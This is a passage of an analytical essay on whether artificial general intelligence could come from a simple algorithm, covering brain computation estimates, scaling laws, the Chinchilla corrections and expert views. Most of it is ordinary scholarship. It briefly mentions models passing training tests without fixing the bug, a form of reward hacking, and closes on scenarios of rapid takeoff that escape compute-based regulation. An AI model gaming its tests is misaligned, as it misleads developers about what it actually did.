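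Many biologists object that a genome does nothing by itself. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied to Kurzweil that the genome is more like data than a program, because the brain comes from cells that read the genome, fold proteins and signal to their neighbours as the embryo grows. A commenter similarly suggested to Byrnes that machinery in the cell and the womb builds parts of the algorithm. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies that machinery too, so the machinery adds little to the total information.

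If we only count information, Byrnes is mostly right. But the genome can be short because chemistry carries out its instructions, and proteins fold without anybody computing how. A computer would have to simulate all of this, which would take far too much computation for a whole developing brain. The genome shows that there is a short recipe that runs on living cells, but engineers need one that runs on chips. Such a recipe probably exists, but they can't infer its length from the genome.

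Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to find the algorithm by reading the genome. He also doesn't think engineers need to copy the whole brain, since part of its design specifies things like which muscles to contract when vomiting. If he is right, the instructions for building a thinking machine could be much shorter than those for building a brain.

### Is there one algorithm for the whole cortex?

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area handles vision and another handles hearing because they receive different inputs. If so, researchers would need to find only one algorithm instead of separate ones for sight, speech and planning.

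Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested part of this idea on ferrets in 2000. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers operated on one half of each brain so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. They later trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only on the side that the normal half of the brain sees. When they moved the light to the other side, the ferrets went to the spout for light, even though the signal could now reach only the auditory cortex. After the researchers destroyed that piece of cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to lights on that side.

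In a companion study, Sur and other colleagues found that the rewired auditory cortex had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. The computer scientist Jacob Cannell relies on this result in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), where he argues that people learn nearly all their important mental skills and little is innate beyond the machinery for learning and reward. He also cites brain scans showing that blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

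These findings are good evidence that one patch of cortex can take over another's work, but they are too narrow to establish the claim about intelligence. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, which Cannell thinks might be due to the crude surgery. More importantly, seeing and hearing are both ways of finding patterns in sensory input, and nobody has shown by rewiring that the same tissue could learn to plan or talk.

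The cortex is also only roughly uniform. Its fourth layer is thick in visual areas and almost absent in the area that controls movement. In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean proposed that different areas of the cortex combine a varied set of elementary computations in different ways. The set could still be manageable, but it would be harder to find than a single algorithm. Byrnes defended the uniform view against Marcus in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020). He has since added a warning that the post contains a number of mistakes and confusions, but he still holds that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform.

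Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't explain why people do science and other mammals don't, because other mammals have one too. The mouse cortex, for example, also has six layers. Size alone may not explain the difference either, because long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in their cortex, roughly twice as many as people. Pilot whales don't have hands, which may explain why they don't build anything, but it's possible that people have some further ingredient.

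### How much computation a brain uses

An algorithm can be short and still need an impractical amount of computation, as AIXI does. The brain seems to show that a practical amount is enough for general intelligence, although it is hard to say how much computation a brain does, since neurons don't multiply numbers.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made an estimate by counting signals. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to process each signal. This gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match what a brain does, given the right software. Over the first 30 years of life, this comes to:

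$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 30\ \text{years}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{s/year}\approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A commenter on Byrnes's post used a slightly lower figure, 3 × 10²³, and estimated that this much computation would cost about $200,000, which a small company could afford. The commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years.

The range of estimates is wide because people know little about what neurons do. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. If all of that detail matters for thinking, the true figure is probably near the top of Carlsmith's range or above it, but if most of it is incidental, a much lower figure would be enough.

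The table compares a human lifetime with two large training runs and two other estimates discussed below. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | one thousandth |
| 30 years of a human brain | 10²⁴ | one twentieth |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
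| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 times |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10⁴¹ | 5,000 trillion times |

GPT-4's training used about as much computation as a human brain does in twenty lifetimes, but the model could not do most of what a competent adult does at work. One explanation is that brains compute much more than Carlsmith's middle estimate. Byrnes prefers the explanation that brains use a far more efficient algorithm. Producing a human mind may also take more computation than one lifetime of learning, because each person starts with whatever evolution has already built in.

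Byrnes's estimate is well below the lifetime figure. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and also to train it from scratch. He bases this guess on "lots of opinions" about what the brain computes, and links to an earlier piece rather than defending it in the post.

Byrnes's numbers are only roughly consistent. He thinks the training would take at least a thousand times less computation than LLM training did in 2022, which means about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. A top gaming card does roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so it would need about three years running nonstop at full speed, whereas he suggests many months. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. Ten of those would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts. If training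 took the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP instead, they would need more than three years.

Memory is a bigger problem for the single card. Storing 100 trillion synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what the largest gaming cards held in 2025. Another commenter on the post argued that moving data is the real bottleneck and that matching a brain would take about 5,000 modern chips, but the commenter got this figure from a chatbot and hadn't checked it. Byrnes's guess could still be right if a program can do without most of the synapses. Neurons are slow and unreliable, so the brain may need many of them to do what a chip does with a few numbers. There is little evidence either way so far, but the guess matters because Aguirre's plan to cap computation would fail if Byrnes were right.

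### What evolution may already have paid for

Counting only the computation in a lifetime assumes that a newborn brain is close to a blank slate. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also considered the opposite extreme, which counts the computation done by all the nervous systems that lived during the evolution that led to humans. Most of these belonged to very small animals such as worms. She estimated that together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over several hundred million years, which is too much computation for anyone to repeat. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10% in her forecast and the lifetime estimate 5%, and gave most of the rest to figures in between.

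In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to evolved wiring they are born with, and much less to clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, for example, and colts walk within hours of birth. Since the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, it has to encode compact rules for forming them, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He starts from the same calculation as Byrnes but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about learning. The calculation is compatible with both views, because connections the genome can't list could either grow by rule or be learned.

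Later work showed that such a bottleneck is feasible, at least for small problems. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues reported in 2024 using small neural networks to generate the connections of much larger ones. This compressed several standard networks by a few orders of magnitude, and even before any training, the large networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On the harder problems, they were also better at learning new tasks. A short genome could therefore pass on a great deal of ability, but these networks did tasks like recognising images, and nobody has shown that people inherit their capacity for science in this way.

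A commenter under Byrnes's post asked why anybody should expect AGI to need about a lifetime's computation when evolution needed so much more. Another answered that evolution is "insanely inefficient". The first replied that evolution also had much more data than a single lifetime provides. They eventually agreed that both estimates deserve some weight.

Both have a point. A large part of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP went into the ordinary behaviour of worms, and an engineer who can study brains and do mathematics has much better methods than random mutation. But an answer can be short and still be hard to find. A hundred bits is about 13 characters of text, yet finding one particular string of that length by blind guessing would take around 10³⁰ attempts. The more of the brain's ability comes from what evolution found by trial and error, the more researchers may have to find for themselves. The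 case from the brain is weakest here, because the genome and the lifetime estimate are evidence that AGI could be short to write down and need little compute to run, but they are little help in estimating how many discoveries away it is.

### What the cortex gets from elsewhere

A learning algorithm also needs something to learn from. A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suggested to Byrnes that the cortex does roughly what an LLM does, building a large model that predicts the world. On this view, LLMs lack what the older parts of the brain supply, and AGI will probably be an LLM with extra parts attached. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the related argument that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, the scores that drive learning. Evolution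 may have given the brain many specific signals, each training part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

Byrnes accepts that the cortex works with other structures. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that AI developers either already use the useful tricks from outside the cortex, such as learning from predictions of future reward, or don't need them. This may be true of the general methods, but it is less obviously true of the particular signals that guide learning. For example, a baby's interest in faces and voices directs its attention to people, from whom it can learn nearly everything else. If such signals took a long time to evolve, researchers may also have a lot of tuning to do.

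Another commenter objected that even the right algorithm would do nothing impressive without years of suitable training. He said he knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who grew up without human company. Byrnes changed a sentence in response to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into a simulation with human abilities. But he doubts that the training would be hard to provide, since bright and curious people teach themselves a great deal once they have a library or the internet.

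Byrnes's favourite example against the idea that children mainly imitate is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In the late 1970s, schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had no shared language, and the children made one up. This is impressive evidence for a learning ability that goes well beyond copying, but it also shows how much that ability depends on a community. Deaf children who grew up alone among hearing people had invented gestures to use at home, but not a full language. Ann Senghas and her colleagues showed in 2004 that younger children who learned from the first group at the schools made the grammar more systematic.

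Culture weakens the savannah argument in a similar way. People with brains much like today's lived for well over 100,000 years before anybody farmed, and science came much later. The brain's design made rockets possible, but each generation had to build on what the one before it had worked out. Byrnes can reply that a machine wouldn't have to repeat this history, because it could read the results. That seems right for existing knowledge, but a machine that learns as well as one person might still be slow to produce new knowledge without many copies or much help.

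### Why nobody has found it

Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed from their work for decades, so if the core of intelligence is simple, somebody should arguably have found it by now. In the early twentieth century, many scientists believed that the whole nervous system was built from simple reflexes. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024) treats that failed theory as a warning against looking for the simplicity of physics in a plainly complex system. Stephen Smith, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, doubts that a simple machine could explain everything the brain is responsible for, including art, love and war. Megha Sehgal, one of twelve neuroscientists interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, doesn't expect anyone to understand the brain in her lifetime and thinks researchers barely understand how a single neuron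 computes.

Smith's doubt isn't a strong objection to Byrnes, because a simple learning algorithm can produce a complicated mind if it learns from a complicated world. Sehgal's doubt is closer to one, because although engineers may not need to understand every neuron, they do need to know which details they can safely ignore.

Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes stay undiscovered for a long time. People had wheels and suitcases long before they combined them. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, may have an elegant proof that nobody has found despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that a technology with huge profits at stake rarely goes undiscovered for years after it becomes possible. His examples show that such delays can happen, but they give no reason to expect a discovery soon, and he allows that it could take 25 years or more.

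Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a better objection in the comments. He thinks a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, yet getting from the basic ideas to current systems took many years of research. He also expects that people would first build a weak and wasteful version of any brain-like algorithm, perhaps combined with an LLM, and improve it gradually. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, while an LLM in training would learn to say what Bob said in the same situation. Byrnes thinks such a reflex would hinder Alice's understanding. Greenblatt answered that LLMs learn more general skills from their training data than this example suggests, and that people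 also learn by imitation.

Another commenter used evolution to argue for gradual progress. Natural selection makes small changes and keeps those that help, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers should then be able to find them one at a time and see some benefit from each. Someone replied by comparing the researchers' task to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder working machines, but a person who copies it part by part may get nothing to move until the last part is in place. Byrnes argued similarly, and added that the last stretch of work could be very short. Both gradual and sudden progress seem possible, depending on whether researchers follow something like evolution's path or take the finished brain apart.

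Some commenters thought researchers had already found the core. One argued that the method behind LLMs is about as simple as anybody could ask for, and that Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm is simpler only because he doesn't know what it is. The commenter noted that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, but not much better. If the design matters so little, most of the improvement must come from scale. Another commenter answered that the designs could all be hitting the same limit because they share the same basic approach. Nobody yet understands the brain's algorithm well enough to settle the dispute by comparing it with the method behind LLMs.

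## The case from machine learning that the route is simple

Many machine-learning researchers also think the route to AGI is simple. Unlike Byrnes, who thinks the most important algorithm is still undiscovered, they think researchers already have the method, which is to train a large neural network on a huge amount of data. They think most of the remaining work is scaling it up.

### The bitter lesson

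Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding actions that work. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

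Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems because it helps within a typical research project, but those gains level off, while methods based on search and learning keep improving as computers do.

Sutton's lesson describes AI's progress well, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is close. His examples are games and perception, where it is easy to tell whether a program has succeeded. People also had to invent each of the winning methods. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image, and it took researchers a long time to learn which such assumptions to keep. His lesson could hold even if AGI requires several more inventions of that size.

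### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It had much the same design as GPT-2 but was 117 times the size. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) took this as evidence for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that they can scale up, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind. Under the weak version, each part of an AGI will benefit from scale, but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one.

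Gwern explained why predicting text might produce intelligence by following a model through its training. He measured its error in bits per character:

- A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5.
- Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3.
- At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense.
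- People predicting the same kind of text manage about 0.7.

As a language model's error falls, what it still has to learn gets harder and makes less difference to the average. Guessing "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name is an obvious mistake, but it adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the error. The last few tenths of a bit would therefore include most of what people mean by understanding, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt or working out what each guest at a dinner party is plotting. A model that predicted text as well as people do would need to be able to do much of their thinking.

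Gwern admitted that he had never found this argument convincing before GPT-3. It reminded him of AIXI, which also solves intelligence in theory. He thought the training might need more text than exists, or the model might only memorise facts. He also wrote that he didn't know what abilities the next large fall in error would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

An early critique, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern judged in 2022 that his hypothesis had held up. The mathematics that models did in 2026 is very hard to reconcile with the critique's prediction, but it isn't a clean test of the strong hypothesis, because developers now follow text prediction with extensive reinforcement learning on problems and tasks. In 2020 Gwern had wondered whether the field would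 soon discuss agents built on huge models of text and video and trained on thousands of tasks, and in October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes".

### What the scaling laws predict

Companies could justify spending so much on larger models partly because they could forecast one result, the models' prediction error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that this error falls smoothly as models, datasets and computation grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range.

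Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their errors:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss there is −ln *p*, and *L* is the average.
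- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited training.
- The constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results of the training runs.

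The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With constants that other researchers later corrected, the formula gives:

$$L=1.817+\frac{482}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}}\approx1.817+0.081+0.075\approx1.97$$

The table compares this with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and with an imaginary model that has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data.

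| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same computation. Chinchilla did better because Gopher was too large for the amount of text it saw. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a model would have 5.5 times the parameters but train on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the computation. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting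 that Kaplan's team had kept the same for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, not what the model can do. Losses of 2.00 and 1.97 mean that the two models gave the right token a typical probability of 13.5% and 13.9%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also warns that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks.

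The last row of the table can support either side. A sceptic would point out that the imaginary model uses a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla but raises the typical probability only to 15.2%, when a perfect predictor would reach about 16.2%. An optimist would reply, as Gwern does, that the remaining errors are the ones that require intelligence. The formula can't settle this because it has no term for abilities.

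The first published constants were also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. One of the original authors confirmed that their fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best constants. The original paper also reported a margin of error so narrow that *Chinchilla Scaling* estimated it would have taken 600,000 training runs to justify.

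A check in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also finds that the margin should have been more than forty times wider. Neither correction changes the finding that size and data should grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the finding holds because α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. But the corrected constants are still rough. The estimate of *B* is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The fitted models also had at most about 16 billion parameters, so predictions about much larger ones are extrapolations.

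Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies also have to pay to run the model afterwards. So they often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### How short the program is

The code for training a language model can be remarkably short. On 12 February 2026, according to Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program of about 200 lines that trains a small model and generates text with it. It uses no outside libraries for neural networks. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, explains how it works:

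1. The program takes one name from a list of 32,000, such as "emma", and has the model predict each letter from the letters before it.
2. It calculates the loss.
3. It works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each of the model's 4,192 parameters would affect the loss.
4. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to the next name.

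After a thousand rounds, which take about a minute on a laptop, the probability the model typically gives to the right letter rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. It can then generate plausible names such as "kamon" and "karia". Karpathy says that everything else in a system like ChatGPT "is just efficiency", and that none of the additions changes the core algorithm.

This is very strong evidence that the learning procedure is short to write down. But the program leaves out efficiency, which matters a great deal. By a rough calculation, Karpathy's program does 2 × 10⁸ FLOP in its minute of training, while Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. At the speed his program runs on his laptop, training Grok 4 would take about five trillion years.

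The power requirement is similarly large. Suppose a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws about a kilowatt, including cooling. Finishing Grok 4's training in 100 days would take around 145,000 chips and 145 megawatts.

Developers also have to supply most of what the model learns from. They collect trillions of tokens of text, remove duplicates, filter out poor material and decide how much of each kind to include. To turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant, they train it on curated conversations, then have people, other models or programs score its answers. To train a model to act, they build environments for it to practise in. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a software project, a bug to fix and a set of tests. Someone has to make sure the model can't pass the tests without fixing the bug. Even ordinary settings, such as how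 quickly to adjust the parameters, need extensive trials on smaller models, because a mistake in a full-scale run can waste millions of dollars.

Roitblat thinks this dependence on people shows that current models can't become generally intelligent. He lists 17 things that people contribute, from training data and the number of layers to the wording of the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, adjusting its parameters. The length of his list is a little misleading, since the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the context size take one short line each in Karpathy's program. The training data and the choice of problems matter much more, because a system that needed people to supply these for every new kind of work wouldn't fully automate thought. People might no longer have to supply them if models learn to write their own exercises and scoring programs, but the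 models would still need some way to tell whether the exercises were any good.

If this route leads to AGI, the method will be short but the training will be very expensive, so Aguirre's plan to cap computation could work.

### A few principles or a mass of content

Long before language models became useful, researchers argued about what intelligence consists of. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about whether AI would improve itself suddenly. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

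Hanson thinks intelligence is mostly a vast store of knowledge and skills, together with the computing power to use it. After the second debate, he wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that new designs contribute little. He therefore thought it quite unlikely that one team would find a design that took its system from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

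Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture mostly comes from deep insights. He also replied well to Hanson that even if a mind needs an enormous amount of content, a small team could still succeed if there is a master trick for acquiring it. Hanson's argument requires that there is no such trick.

Yudkowsky was earlier much more hostile to simple theories. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he denied that intelligence is "the complex expression of a simple principle" and described it as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. Removing one would be like removing the heart from a body, which would stop the body working rather than make it less efficient. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that a single discovery would explain all of intelligence, and blamed it for a series of projects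 that each tried one idea and then discarded it. This is compatible with his later view if there are many deep insights, but he seems to have become more optimistic about how much a few could achieve.

Both men got something right about language models. Hanson was right that cheap hardware would revive old methods and that most of a model's ability would come from its content. But a single learning procedure extracted that content from text, so people didn't have to enter it piece by piece. The procedure looks a lot like Yudkowsky's master trick, except that it works only with vast amounts of computation and learns from content people had already produced. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions were better, gave Hanson credit because the most exciting systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not make new knowledge themselves.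 The claim about new knowledge is less true now that models have proved new theorems.

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, suggested a third possibility, that AI would develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, including services that design new services. Together they could do everything an AGI could, without any single system having all the abilities. Developers have instead mostly built general models and used them for everything, although they now have many copies work together on separate parts of a job. Drexler's services would still automate thought, so his proposal is more an objection to the idea of a single machine taking over than to that of machines replacing human work.

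### Legg's theorem about simple predictors

Shane Legg proved in 2006, four years before he co-founded DeepMind, that a very powerful general predictor can't be simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he considers endless sequences of zeros and ones, each produced by some computer program. The complexity of a sequence, *K*(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor *p* is a program that sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that, for some fixed number *c*:

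$$\text{if } p \text{ learns every sequence } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega)\le n,\ \text{then } K(p)>n-c$$

The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor *p*.
2. Write a program that runs *p* on the sequence so far, sees which bit it predicts next and outputs the opposite bit. Repeat this forever.
3. *p* gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
4. The new program consists of *p* plus a few extra instructions, so the complexity of the sequence is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*.
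5. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of more than *n* − *c* itself.

The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data. It seems to count against the idea that 200 lines of code could be the core of a general intelligence. A program of that length is perhaps 60,000 bits, so it will completely fail to predict some sequence that is only slightly more complex than the program itself.

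One might reply that a learning program starts simple but becomes complex as it absorbs data. This doesn't escape the theorem. Everything the program learns comes from running its short code on what it has seen, so the definition of *p* already includes the learning, and the contrary sequence will fool it however long it studies. (If developers freeze a trained model's parameters, the frozen model is a different and much more complex predictor, because the parameters contain information from the training text.)

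But a machine could be dangerous even if the theorem applies to it. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some sequences that are far more complex than they are. A program that always guesses zero, for example, will eventually stop making mistakes on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. Events in the real world aren't normally chosen to contradict a machine's predictions, although a rival with a copy of the machine might try to work out what it predicts and do the opposite. If human brains are computable, the theorem also applies to them, and people manage well enough without being universal predictors.

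Legg's result is therefore more relevant to how researchers could find a powerful predictor than to whether a short learning program could match people. He also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors that are more than moderately complex. Researchers may have to find the ones that work by experiment, which is largely how machine learning has progressed anyway.

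### Are language models enough?

The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly confident in the current approach. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. In February 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than computation, data, length of training and a goal that scales. He said reinforcement learning was now producing the same kind of steady gains as text prediction had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in December 2025. He thought scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and could be the whole of it, but suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Sarma and colleagues report that some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

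Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was one of the earliest believers in scaling. He told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. His main worry was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but will probably have a less impressive career than one who did well after 100.

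Sutton doesn't think language models follow his lesson. In September 2025 he argued, also to Patel, that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of researchers relying too much on human knowledge. Reinforcement learning on tasks partly answers his objection, because a model that tries to fix a bug is trained on whether the fix worked. But the learning mostly stops when the company releases the model, whereas Sutton wants a system that keeps learning for as long as it runs.

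Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, said in 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes per second through the eyes, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train the largest language models. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. But I expect this to matter more for robots than for automated researchers, since people blind from birth take in far less data and reason just as well.

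François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in a 2025 talk that making models larger had barely improved their ability to handle unfamiliar problems. By his account, a 50,000-fold increase in the scale of basic language models had raised their scores on his first test only from 0% to about 10%. Scores rose sharply once developers let models adapt and reason while working on a problem. Chollet takes this as evidence that a new idea was necessary. One could equally call that idea a fairly small addition to the existing method, especially now that GPT-6 Astra has done so well on his third test.

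People can fear AI without believing that scale is enough, as Yudkowsky does. In a published conversation with Richard Ngo, recorded in 2021, he discussed what GPT-3 showed. He gave Amodei credit for something like an advance prediction, but he wasn't convinced that anyone could get human-equivalent performance just by extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters.

These opinions are hard to weigh. The company heads need investors to believe in scaling, and Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have all started companies that are pursuing other approaches. Most of the sceptical statements also predate the results of 2026, although the models do poorly on tasks that require judgement, which is roughly what we would expect if Sutskever's worry is correct. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches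 would produce AGI.

However, most of the sceptics don't claim that AGI is hopelessly complicated. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years, and Sutton thinks the right principles are general and fairly simple. They disagree with Altman and Amodei mainly about whether AGI needs a few more discoveries or none.

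## How suddenly automated thought could arrive

Automated thought could arrive suddenly in two ways. Someone could discover a simple algorithm for general intelligence that needs little computing power, and build AGI on existing computers. This would be a case of step 2 of the argument, that the route to AGI is simpler than most people expect. Or AI systems could take over AI research, with each generation building the next faster than people could have. This is step 3, and it could produce AGI quickly even if that takes thousands of small improvements, as long as machines can make them.

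A few people with ordinary hardware could make the discovery, whereas automated research would probably happen inside a company with enormous data centres, so the two would also look different to outsiders.

### A small group with a cheap algorithm

Byrnes, who thinks the human cortex runs a simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, describes the small-group scenario in the most detail. He expects a system based on that algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, because few people would pay attention to it until it could do something language models can't. He thinks getting from that point to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research (30 would be fifteen people working for two years). By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He guesses the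 step would take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run doing it within a week.

This would leave very little time for warnings, and most current rules wouldn't apply. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Byrnes guesses that training brain-like AGI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/500 of the European threshold. Even a training run that used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years would reach only about a tenth of that threshold. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Governments would have to police researchers who test toy models and post the results online, which he considers hopeless.

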